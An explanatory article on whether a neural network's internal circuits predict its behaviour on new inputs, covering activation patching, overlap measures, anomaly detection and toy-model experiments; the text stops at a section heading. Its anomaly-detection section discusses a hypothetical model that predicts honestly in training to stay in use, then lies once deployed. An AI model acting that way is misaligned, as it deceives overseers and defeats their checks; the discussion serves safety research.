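# Predicting how a neural network will handle new inputs from the internal pathways they use

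## What it means for a new input to reuse an internal pathway

A language model is a neural network that receives text and predicts how it continues. Its behavior comes from training, which adjusts its numerical parameters until the predictions are good, rather than from rules written by its developers. Even the developers understand only part of how the finished network works, so they judge it mainly by its answers to test questions, which cover a small fraction of what users will type.

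A model may complete "44 + 22 =" with 66 and still fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words, and every model did worse with words. A person who knows the number words would see the two versions as the same problem, but the components a network uses to add digits may not be the ones it uses to process the words. If they differ, someone examining the network's internals might be able to predict errors before checking any answers.

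A pathway is the set of internal components that carry the computation from an input to the model's output. Familiar inputs are the kind for which someone has already checked the model's behaviour and located its pathway, which here means the sums written in digits. Novel inputs differ from these in wording, format, language, style or situation. The question is whether knowing that a novel input uses the same pathway as familiar inputs helps to predict what the model will do with it.

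Moving from familiar to novel inputs is a distribution shift, meaning that the model receives different kinds of inputs from those it was trained or tested on. Writing the sum in words produces what *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) calls covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), large language models have some resilience to mild shifts of this type because of their extensive training data. Under severe shifts, such as a different language or highly specialised jargon, performance can drop abruptly. It is hard to tell from a prompt's text alone which shifts will be severe for a given model, which is one reason to examine the model's internal pathways.

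### The parts of a network, and circuits

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. In the sum 44 + 22, for example, they move information about both numbers and the plus sign to the last position before the answer. The MLP block works on each position separately and computes thousands of intermediate numbers, each the activity of one MLP unit, or neuron.

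Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list of numbers at each position the residual stream. Every head and every MLP block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back into it, so at any depth the stream is a plain sum:

stream after layer L = the token's starting numbers + all head outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

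A component in layer 3 can therefore affect one in layer 20 directly. An experimenter can also replace one component's contribution and leave the others in place. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

A circuit is a pathway that researchers have located using a stated method. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a subgraph of the model's computations, whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Many studies keep only the nodes. Some studies locate a circuit for a single prompt, while others average over many examples of a task to describe the task as a whole.

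Whether two circuits look the same can depend on how finely their components are divided. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares models that have between 234 and 1,188 components when counted as attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when counted as individual MLP units. Two circuits can look identical at the coarser level because both include, for example, the MLP block of layer 12, yet depend on quite different units within that block.

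### Activation patching

The standard test of whether a component matters is activation patching, which copies the component's activity from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. For the sum in digits it works like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. De Varda and colleagues flip the sign: the original prompt is "44 + 22 =" and the altered prompt is "44 - 22 =", with answers 66 and 22.
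2. Run the model on the original prompt and save the activity of every unit.
3. Run the model on the altered prompt, but overwrite one unit's activity with its saved value, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from 22 towards 66.
5. Repeat for the next unit.

The choice of altered prompt determines what the test can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching with activity from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence identifies those that track the language. Similarly, a unit that behaves identically for 44 + 22 and 44 - 22 will not show up in the sign-flip test, even if the model needs it to do the sum, so a circuit from that test covers only the part of the pathway that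 responds to the sign.

The direction of copying also affects which units are found. The steps above copy from the original run into the altered one and find units that are sufficient to restore the answer 66. Copying the other way finds units that are necessary to keep it. If either of two units alone is enough to produce 66, spoiling one changes nothing, so a search for necessary units misses both. If the output needs both units, restoring only one doesn't bring back the answer, so a search for sufficient units misses both.

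Researchers test whole circuits in similar ways. Ablation removes or neutralises components to see what depends on them. Another test keeps the circuit intact and feeds the rest of the network activity from the altered prompt. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call a circuit faithful if the model's behaviour on the task survives this second test. Few circuits pass perfectly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. So some of the real pathway usually lies outside the circuit, and a new input could use that part without a comparison of circuits revealing it.

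Another limit is that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. If patching locates a circuit on prompts with digits, researchers must measure separately whether the model also uses it for words. This limit is why predicting how a network will handle new inputs from its internal pathways remains an open question.

### Attribution patching

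Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every unit and every pair of prompts, which is impractical with hundreds of thousands of units. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a fast approximation that scores all of them at once:

score of unit i = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered one, aᵢ is the unit's activity, and M is the output measure. The last factor is the gradient of M on the altered prompt, which is how much M changes per unit of activity for a small change in aᵢ. De Varda and colleagues define M as the log-probability of the model's answer to the original prompt minus that of its answer to the altered prompt, rescaled to be 0 on the altered prompt and 1 on the original. Suppose a unit has activity 0.8 on the original prompt and 0.3 on the altered one, with a gradient of 0.2. Its score is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so giving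 the unit its original activity while the model processes the altered prompt should raise M from 0 to about 0.10, a tenth of its value on the original prompt.

Scoring all units takes two forward runs and one backward run (the pass that computes gradients). Nanda estimates that this requires 30,000 times less computation than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers.

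The formula loses accuracy because it assumes that the network responds linearly, so that doubling a change doubles its effect. For the connections between components in its experiments, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that attribution scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and tended to overstate them by about a factor of two. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the nonlinear response of the layers after the patched component. The score is especially misleading when the gradient is zero at the altered prompt, because the score is then zero however much a full-sized change would matter. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

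Exact measurements can also improve the estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched a small sample of components and used the errors in their estimated scores to adjust the other scores. On a single prompt, this left up to 26% less error than using the same computation to check the largest scores. They also estimated each component's typical error from earlier prompts of the same task. On fact-completion prompts, correcting for that error reduced the error in components' average effects over new prompts by 75% to 79%, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Attribution patching is good enough to find candidates, but a study that relies on it should confirm its main result with some real patching.

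### Overlap and loading

Once we have a circuit for the familiar inputs, called the reference circuit, we can measure reuse in two simple ways. One is to find a second circuit on the novel inputs and measure its overlap with the first. This overlap, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of components the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

In a model of 1,000 units, the circuits for digits and words might have 10 units each, with 3 units in both. Together the circuits would contain 17 different units, so their overlap would be 3/17, or about 0.18. That is more than thirty times the average expected by chance, though it looks low on a scale from 0 to 1. Two circuits of 10 units drawn at random would share 0.1 units on average, and their overlap would average about 0.005.

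The chance level depends on the size of the circuits, so an overlap figure is close to meaningless without the circuit size. De Varda and colleagues use the top-scoring 1% of units, as in the toy model, which gives a chance level of about 0.005 for any large network. If each circuit contained 30% of the units, the largest share that Li and Subramani tried for the circuits of single inputs, the chance level would be about 0.18.

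*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses to work out who receives an object in a sentence and to name the colour of an object mentioned earlier. Of the 32 attention heads that appear in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) appear in both.

Overlap says which components two circuits share and nothing about what those components do. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* concludes that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness, because two methods can recover much the same components and still produce circuits of different quality. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) accordingly separates structural overlap, the Jaccard index, from functional overlap: how well the circuit for one task reproduces the model's behaviour on another. Functional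 overlap can be high where structural overlap is small. (Research on image classifiers often skips circuits and compares whole patterns of activity, using measures of representation similarity.)

The other measure, loading, applies to one input at a time. It is the sum of that input's attribution scores over the units of the reference circuit. Suppose that one sum in words gives the ten units of the digit circuit these scores:

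0.12, 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0, −0.01, −0.02

The loading is 0.36. If the scores for a second arithmetic problem are 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0, 0, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.01, its loading is 0.03, and the digit circuit has hardly anything to do with the model's answer. Loading is better for comparing inputs than as a percentage of the computation because, as Nanda points out, attribution scores add up properly within a layer but not across layers. An early unit has part of its effect through later ones, so the total can count the same influence twice. A low loading also doesn't show what the model used instead of the circuit, or whether it did anything useful.

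### What a study can predict

Claims that a network's internals "predict generalization" can refer to three kinds of prediction. A study may predict which of several models will handle new inputs best, which kinds of input a given model will handle worse (Italian number words compared with English ones, for instance), or which individual inputs it will get wrong. Overlap suits the first two because it usually compares circuits averaged over many inputs. The third needs a measure that applies to single inputs, such as loading. Success at one kind of prediction does not guarantee success at another. For example, a measure could rank ten models perfectly because the larger ones have both more overlap and better accuracy, yet not help identify which sums any one model will get wrong.

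Three statistics recur in reports of success:

- Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1.
- Rank correlation measures the agreement between two orderings, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and ignores the distances between items.
- AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case, such as a sum the model gets right, above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing.

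All of them need enough cases to be informative. There are only six ways to rank three formats, so a measure with no predictive value has a one in six chance of ranking them correctly.

The hypothesis that reuse predicts behaviour combines two claims. The first is that if a new input does not engage the reference circuit, the model will not handle it the way it handles familiar inputs. The second is that if the new input does engage the circuit, the model will handle it that way. Either claim could be true while the other is false.

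The first half fails if the model has another route to the same answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe one such route, "backup" attention heads that take over a task when an experimenter disables the usual ones. The second half fails if the circuit runs but the answer is wrong. For example, a model might misread "twenty-two" as 20, add it to 44 with the same units it uses for digits, and produce 64.

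When developers want to keep a familiar behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, it is reassuring if a new input reuses the pathway behind it and a warning sign if the input does not. For a harmful behaviour, the reverse is true.

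## Why reuse might predict behaviour, and how the inference can fail

Anyone who forecasts a network's behaviour from a shared pathway relies on an argument with three premises:

1. A known mechanism produces the model's behaviour on familiar inputs.
2. What has changed in the new input does not matter to that mechanism.
3. The new input runs the same mechanism.

If all three premises hold, the behaviour should carry over to the new input. A mechanism here is what the components of a pathway compute together, so a list of the components describes only part of it. The second premise is necessary because a mechanism can run as usual on distorted information, such as a misread "twenty-two".

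*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger version of this inference as a common assumption: a model will succeed on a new kind of input if and only if it has learned a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task. The three premises support a weaker conclusion, since they don't establish whether the model's behaviour on familiar inputs was correct. Even so, each premise is harder to establish than it looks.

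### Testing the premises

A group of neurons can easily be mistaken for the mechanism behind an answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 MLP neurons that had large effects on how a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and for ten new questions, where zeroing them cut the preference by 24%.

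Researchers usually take results like these as good evidence that they have found what produces an answer. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the activity they had on other capital questions, the model's preference barely moved. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so they probably carried no information specific to Paris. The model needs them roughly as a calculator needs its battery. Someone who took them for the mechanism would probably find them in use on any question of this form, including the ones the model gets wrong.

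With the second premise, it is easy to confuse what matters to the task with what matters to the model. In one task used by Huang and colleagues, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign makes no difference to the comparison, so a model with a systematic solution should ignore it, but changes of this kind lowered the model's accuracy. Even when a detail is plainly irrelevant to the task, it takes an experiment to find out whether it affects the model.

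Overlap and loading are only indirect evidence about the third premise, because two inputs can engage the same components for different reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of making AI systems safe, has proposed comparing those reasons directly.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Paul Christiano set out the proposal in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information that it represents internally but its outputs don't reveal.) His example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The predicted picture is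 the same in each case, so checking it doesn't show whether the diamond is safe.

Christiano would start from trusted inputs, on which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and explain why the model's weights produce that prediction on those inputs. He would then ask how much of the output on a new input this explanation covers. If f is the output of interest, E[f] its average over the trusted inputs and x* the new input, he would ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that already made f vary on the trusted inputs. If too little does, the method flags the input. The test concerns how the model processes the input, so a strange-looking input can pass and an ordinary-looking one can fail.

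A real explanation would combine many reasons, and some of them might be bad even on trusted inputs. For example, the diamond might appear safe on those inputs because nobody tried to steal it in 99.5% of cases, because a defence stopped a thief in 0.4%, and because someone tampered with the cameras in 0.1%. The researchers can't tell which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for at most 1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases could therefore be the complete set of good ones, and "nobody tried" is such a set by itself. If the diamond appears safe on a new input because of tampering, that set doesn't explain why it appears safe, so the method raises an alarm.

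It raises the same alarm if a clever defence saved the diamond, since "nobody tried" doesn't cover that case either. Christiano considers this a severe problem, because it flags a good new solution just as it flags a theft. If successful defences made up more of the trusted data, say 5% of cases, any set that reached 99% would have to include them, and the false alarm would go away.

He also suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe, which is also why they agree when nobody tries to steal it. When a thief fakes both readings, they agree only because of the thief. A method that traced the two readings back to their common cause might distinguish a successful defence from a theft.

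This depends on having a definition of "explanation" and a way to find explanations, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had neither in 2022. It still has no working detector. Mike Winer's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Winer says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

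Since 2025 ARC has worked on the more basic problem of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, at least as well as running it on random samples would. One of its best results is a method that beats sampling for simple networks, on average over possible settings of their weights. Trained language models are much harder. In *Returning to ARC*, written when he came back as executive director in 2026, Christiano points out that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

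His plan is still to explain behaviour in training and use the explanation to forecast behaviour elsewhere, including when a model's accuracy will drop under a distribution shift. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, warns that a search for explanations focused on performance could miss a hidden harmful tendency if the tendency doesn't affect performance in training. In a 2026 reply, ARC says it now has much clearer answers to most of the questions the critique raised, though not necessarily more comforting ones. Other researchers are working without a full theory. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), for example, tests practical detectors on deliberately modified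 datasets.

### When a comparison of components misleads

The same components can perform different computations. Take a single unit whose activity is

max(0, a + b − c)

where a and b are each 0 or 1, and another component sets c according to the context. With c = 1, the unit is active only if a and b are both 1. With c = 0, it is active if either of them is. For a = 1 and b = 0 the two contexts give different results, yet a circuit that lists components could be identical in both.

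Something similar happens in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues on identifying who receives an object in a sentence. An attention head that moves the recipient's name to the output can carry entirely different internal signals when the sentence follows a different template. The head kept its overall role in that case, so the different signals did no harm.

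Christiano's proposal was partly a response to a more worrying possibility, that a model might predict accurately during training only because accuracy keeps it in use, then give deliberately false predictions once deployed. He expects the same parts of the model to produce both the honest and the dishonest predictions. If so, even perfect overlap between the parts used in training and in deployment would not show that the deployed model's predictions are honest.

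Different components can perform the same computation, so low overlap in components is weak evidence that behaviour will change. For example, when backup heads take over, the model gives the same answer using different components.

There may be no single correct circuit to compare against. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a combination of logic gates. When they repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network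 had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

These networks are far simpler than a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might fade at larger scales, but they think anyone who believes this has to show why. In a larger network that they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Some evidence also comes from language models. Yavuz found questions for which two groups of neurons that did not overlap could each switch a model's answer, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for one copying task that differed in structure but worked on one another's inputs.

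How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic view, on which several incompatible explanations are acceptable as long as they help to predict or control behaviour. This is a problem for forecasting when explanations that agree on every familiar input give different forecasts for a new one, because the familiar data give no reason to prefer one forecast. If all the candidate circuits give the same forecast, it doesn't matter which one a researcher found.

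### When the pathway runs and a later step fails

A reference circuit may cover only part of the route from input to answer. Yavuz tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions, such as naming the capital of Hamlet's country. Every model got at least 19 of 20 right on each step when the steps were asked separately, but only 11 or 12 right when one question combined them. The usual mistake was to give the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark".

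A model that answers "Denmark" has evidently identified the country. If a researcher had located the circuit for that step and checked whether the combined question engaged it, they would probably have found that it clearly did, even though the model's answer was wrong.

Yavuz also produced this mistake on purpose. For questions that the models answered correctly, he copied the activity of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone into the run on the full question. The models then began their answer with the halfway result in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the activity of 12 random neurons never switched the answer. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activity copied from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer. The copying affected only the last position in the prompt, so a small change there was enough to spoil the answer even though everything the models had computed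 at earlier positions was intact.

### When the pathway was wrong from the start

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there.

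The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

A success rate alone could have hidden the problem by suggesting that the agent had partly learned to look for coins. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have succeeded slightly more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and so ran into more coins on its way.

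Langosco and colleagues tested what rule their agent followed by building levels with an end wall that it could pass through. An agent that had learned to go to the wall should have stopped there, but theirs went through and kept moving right all 114 times that it reached the wall. However, the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on those values. Someone who had examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

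The experiment did not trace the pathway behind the agent's movements, but suppose a researcher had traced it and correctly described it as "run right and avoid obstacles". All three premises would hold: the pathway produced the behaviour in training, it does not depend on the coin's position, and it runs again when the coin is moved. It follows that the agent will run to the end of the level, which is what it did. A researcher who had labelled the same pathway "fetch the coin" would see the same reuse and expect the agent to fetch the coin. The training levels would not have exposed this mistake, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

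Reuse is therefore evidence about whether a behaviour will continue, but whether that behaviour is right or safe depends on what the pathway computes and what the new situation requires. An old mechanism can produce a bad result, as with the moved coin, and a new one can produce a good result, as with the defended diamond.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could handle coins anywhere. Levels like these help because running right and fetching the coin sometimes require different moves. To find out which rule a trained network follows, researchers likewise need inputs on which the candidate rules would produce different outputs.

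## Experiments on small models trained to have several possible rules

Some researchers deliberately recreate the accidental ambiguity of CoinRun's training levels by training many small models on data that fit two rules equally well. They then test each model on inputs where the rules give different answers. All the models do well on familiar inputs, so their scores there don't reveal which rule each one follows. The researchers want to know whether they can identify the rule from the model's internal activity on those same familiar inputs.

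Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations of a model's internals should predict its failures before they happen. Small models are good for testing this because researchers can choose the possible rules and train hundreds of models instead of one.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data:

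- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

The counting rule and the nesting rule both accept `(())` and both reject `()))`. Every training string was like one of these, so the rules always agreed. They disagree about `())(`, which has two brackets of each kind, but two of its first three brackets are closing ones. The new inputs were 1,000 strings like this, which a model accepts if it follows the counting rule and rejects if it follows the nesting rule.

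The models had one to three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also varied the weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks a network's parameters, so the ones the task doesn't need tend toward zero. For each combination of settings, they trained 15 models that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data.

Every model classified at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly. Of the novel strings, 66 models accepted every one, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%. Only three of those 28 rejected them all, so most models that learned the nesting rule learned it imperfectly. Chance had a large effect, since models with identical settings sometimes differed by more than 90 percentage points in the share of novel strings they rejected.

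### Attention heads that predict the rule

These models produce their answer at a marker that ends the string. Li and colleagues examined how much attention each head paid to earlier positions from there. They were interested in "violations", the positions at which closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. They call a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separates violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both. There were two main types:

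- A violation-detecting head always pays more attention to the violations.
- A sign-matching head pays more attention to the violations if the whole string has too many closing brackets, and more attention to the other positions if it doesn't.

In `)(((`, for example, the only violation is the first bracket. A violation-detecting head attends mostly to that bracket, while a sign-matching head attends mostly to the other three. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had the sign-matching type, 9% had the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

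One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule. The researchers used the presence of a hierarchical head to predict which of the 180 deeper models would reject most of the novel strings. Of the models with such a head, 96% did. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of the strings had one, so some models nested brackets without a recognisable hierarchical head. Finding a head is therefore strong evidence that a model learned the nesting rule, and much more informative than not finding one.

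Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) reported an early version of this result in a workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*. The later work adds a test on models not used to build the predictor. Li and colleagues fitted predictors to 150 models, tested them on the other 120, and repeated this with 50 random splits. In a harder test, they held out all 30 models that shared a particular depth and weight decay.

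They compared three predictors. One was the presence of a hierarchical head. Another used five general attention statistics, such as how much attention goes to the last tenth of the string. The third used only the model's depth, heads per layer and weight decay, without looking at its internals. The table gives each predictor's AUC for identifying models that follow the nesting rule.

| Predictor | Random split | Unseen depth and weight decay |
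|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random splits, someone who knew only how each model had been trained would have done better than someone who looked inside it, partly because depth alone rules out nesting for a third of the models.

The harder test removes that advantage, but the 0.54 is weaker evidence against the training settings than it looks. All the models in each held-out group had the same depth and weight decay, so the predictor could use only the number of heads per layer, which made no significant difference to the rule. The scores of 0.73 and 0.75 are more informative, because they show that the internals contain information about the effects of chance in training, which the settings cannot provide. Even so, a predictor that scores 0.73 ranks about a quarter of model pairs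 in the wrong order.

### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 larger models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. To form a question, a model has to move an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. It could move the first auxiliary in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. These were the same word in every statement the models were trained to turn into a question, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

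The two rules give different results when a model turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. A model that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while one that uses the sentence's structure to move the main clause's auxiliary produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

The researchers looked for heads that, just before the question begins, pay substantial attention to the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 models. The presence of such a head predicted whether held-out models followed the structural rule with an AUC of 0.76. Of the 59 models with the head, 76% (about 45) followed the structural rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. Models with the head made up 85% of all those that followed the rule. The head is useful evidence, but much less decisive than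 in the bracket models. Nobody could have made this prediction from the training settings, because the 79 models had the same design and differed essentially only in their random seeds.

The training data can also be a good predictor. Li and colleagues took their training procedure from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which also had models copy statements unchanged. When none of these statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", none of 50 models learned the structural rule. When all the statements had such a clause, models strongly favoured that rule.

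When trained on a mixture of statements, some models settled on one rule and others kept switching between rules, though their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect throughout training. A prediction based on the internals of a model that keeps switching could therefore be out of date after a little more training, and checking its accuracy on familiar sentences would not reveal the change.

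More varied data can also prevent a model from relying on particular words. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on data in which certain tokens always filled certain roles. When the researchers reversed those roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but models with a larger vocabulary still succeeded.

### Predictive heads that work against the rule

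A head could predict whether a model will follow the nesting rule without helping it to do so. To test whether the heads help, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions. This ablation removes any tracking of violations and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In principle, a transformer can still check nesting with uniform attention.

Removing violation-detecting heads made models worse at rejecting the novel strings, which suggests that those heads help to implement the nesting rule. Removing sign-matching heads made models better at it, so these heads seem to interfere with nesting even though they are more common in models that nest. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same results, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

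The reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their attention on the novel strings. When they classify heads on familiar strings, as a real forecast must, ablation tends to reduce nesting in models with either type of head. Some heads change type between familiar and novel strings, and 25% of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on novel ones. The experiment therefore shows that a predictive head can work against the behaviour it predicts, but not that the heads used for the forecast generally do.

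In the question-forming models, by contrast, ablating the predictive heads changed average accuracy on novel sentences by less than one percentage point and didn't change accuracy on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, rather than as a general rule. In these experiments, a feature didn't have to cause a behaviour to predict it well, though researchers disagree about whether this is true in general.

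Ablating a head on familiar inputs was also a poor guide to what the head does on novel ones. In the bracket models, ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but its effects on novel strings were often large. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A weak correlation is not very surprising when one of the quantities hardly varies, but a researcher who saw that ablation did almost no harm on familiar strings might still wrongly conclude that the attention patterns didn't matter. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on novel ones.

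### A leftover rule

Some models followed neither of the rules the researchers had planned for. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 accepted novel strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected those that began with a closing one.

These models must have used a better method on familiar strings than the shortcut, and that method did not control their answers to novel strings. The shortcut would have accepted all the valid familiar strings but also about half of the invalid ones, for an accuracy of around 75%, whereas the models scored at least 99%.

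Li and colleagues think the shortcut comes from a leftover circuit, which they call vestigial. In their account, the model learns the first-symbol rule early in training, then learns to suppress it on familiar strings when it finds a better method. The circuit remains and takes over when the inputs change.

Two observations support this. Many one-layer models that ended up counting brackets had apparently gone through a first-symbol phase earlier in training. None of the one-layer models trained with weight decay kept the shortcut, as expected if weight decay removes circuits that are no longer useful. However, the researchers inferred the circuit from the models' answers and did not locate it inside them.

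If they are right, leftover circuits are a serious problem for forecasts based on a reference circuit. Activation patching on familiar strings would probably miss a circuit that doesn't affect the answers there, so a researcher could correctly describe everything that matters on familiar inputs and still not know about the circuit that determines the answer to a new one.

### Why models can combine some facts and not others

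For a model that has to combine facts, researchers have explained in more detail why a pathway works on some new inputs and fails on others. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on 40,000 made-up facts of the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The models also saw two-step questions, such as when Barack's wife was born, which they had to answer without writing out the intermediate step. In this example, Michelle is the "bridge" between the two facts.

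The researchers left 5% of the facts out of all the two-step questions in training. The model learned each of these "uncombined facts" separately but never had to combine it with another.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but could answer at most 9.2% of new two-step questions, even when the questions used facts it had combined before. With about 50 times as much training, it could answer nearly all the new questions that used such facts. Improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. But even after two million steps, the model had not learned to answer questions made from two facts that it had never combined with any others.

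Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching to trace the circuit. The lower layers look up the first fact and find the bridge, which the upper layers then use to look up the second fact. Since an ordinary transformer has different parameters in each layer, the upper layers can't use facts stored in the lower ones and need their own copy. Training favors making that copy only for facts that the model has to use in the second step, so the upper layers lack facts that were never combined with others during training.

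The first half of the circuit still worked on the uncombined facts, and the middle layers contained the correct bridge. Someone who checked only the first step would have missed the failure, as with the question about Hamlet's country.

When the model instead had to compare two facts, by saying which of two people was older, it did learn to handle facts it had not seen combined in training. It looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, and the upper layers only had to compare them, so the model needed only one copy of each fact. Both tasks require two facts and look equally difficult, so the difference would have been hard to predict without knowing how the circuits were arranged.

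### Testing the storage explanation

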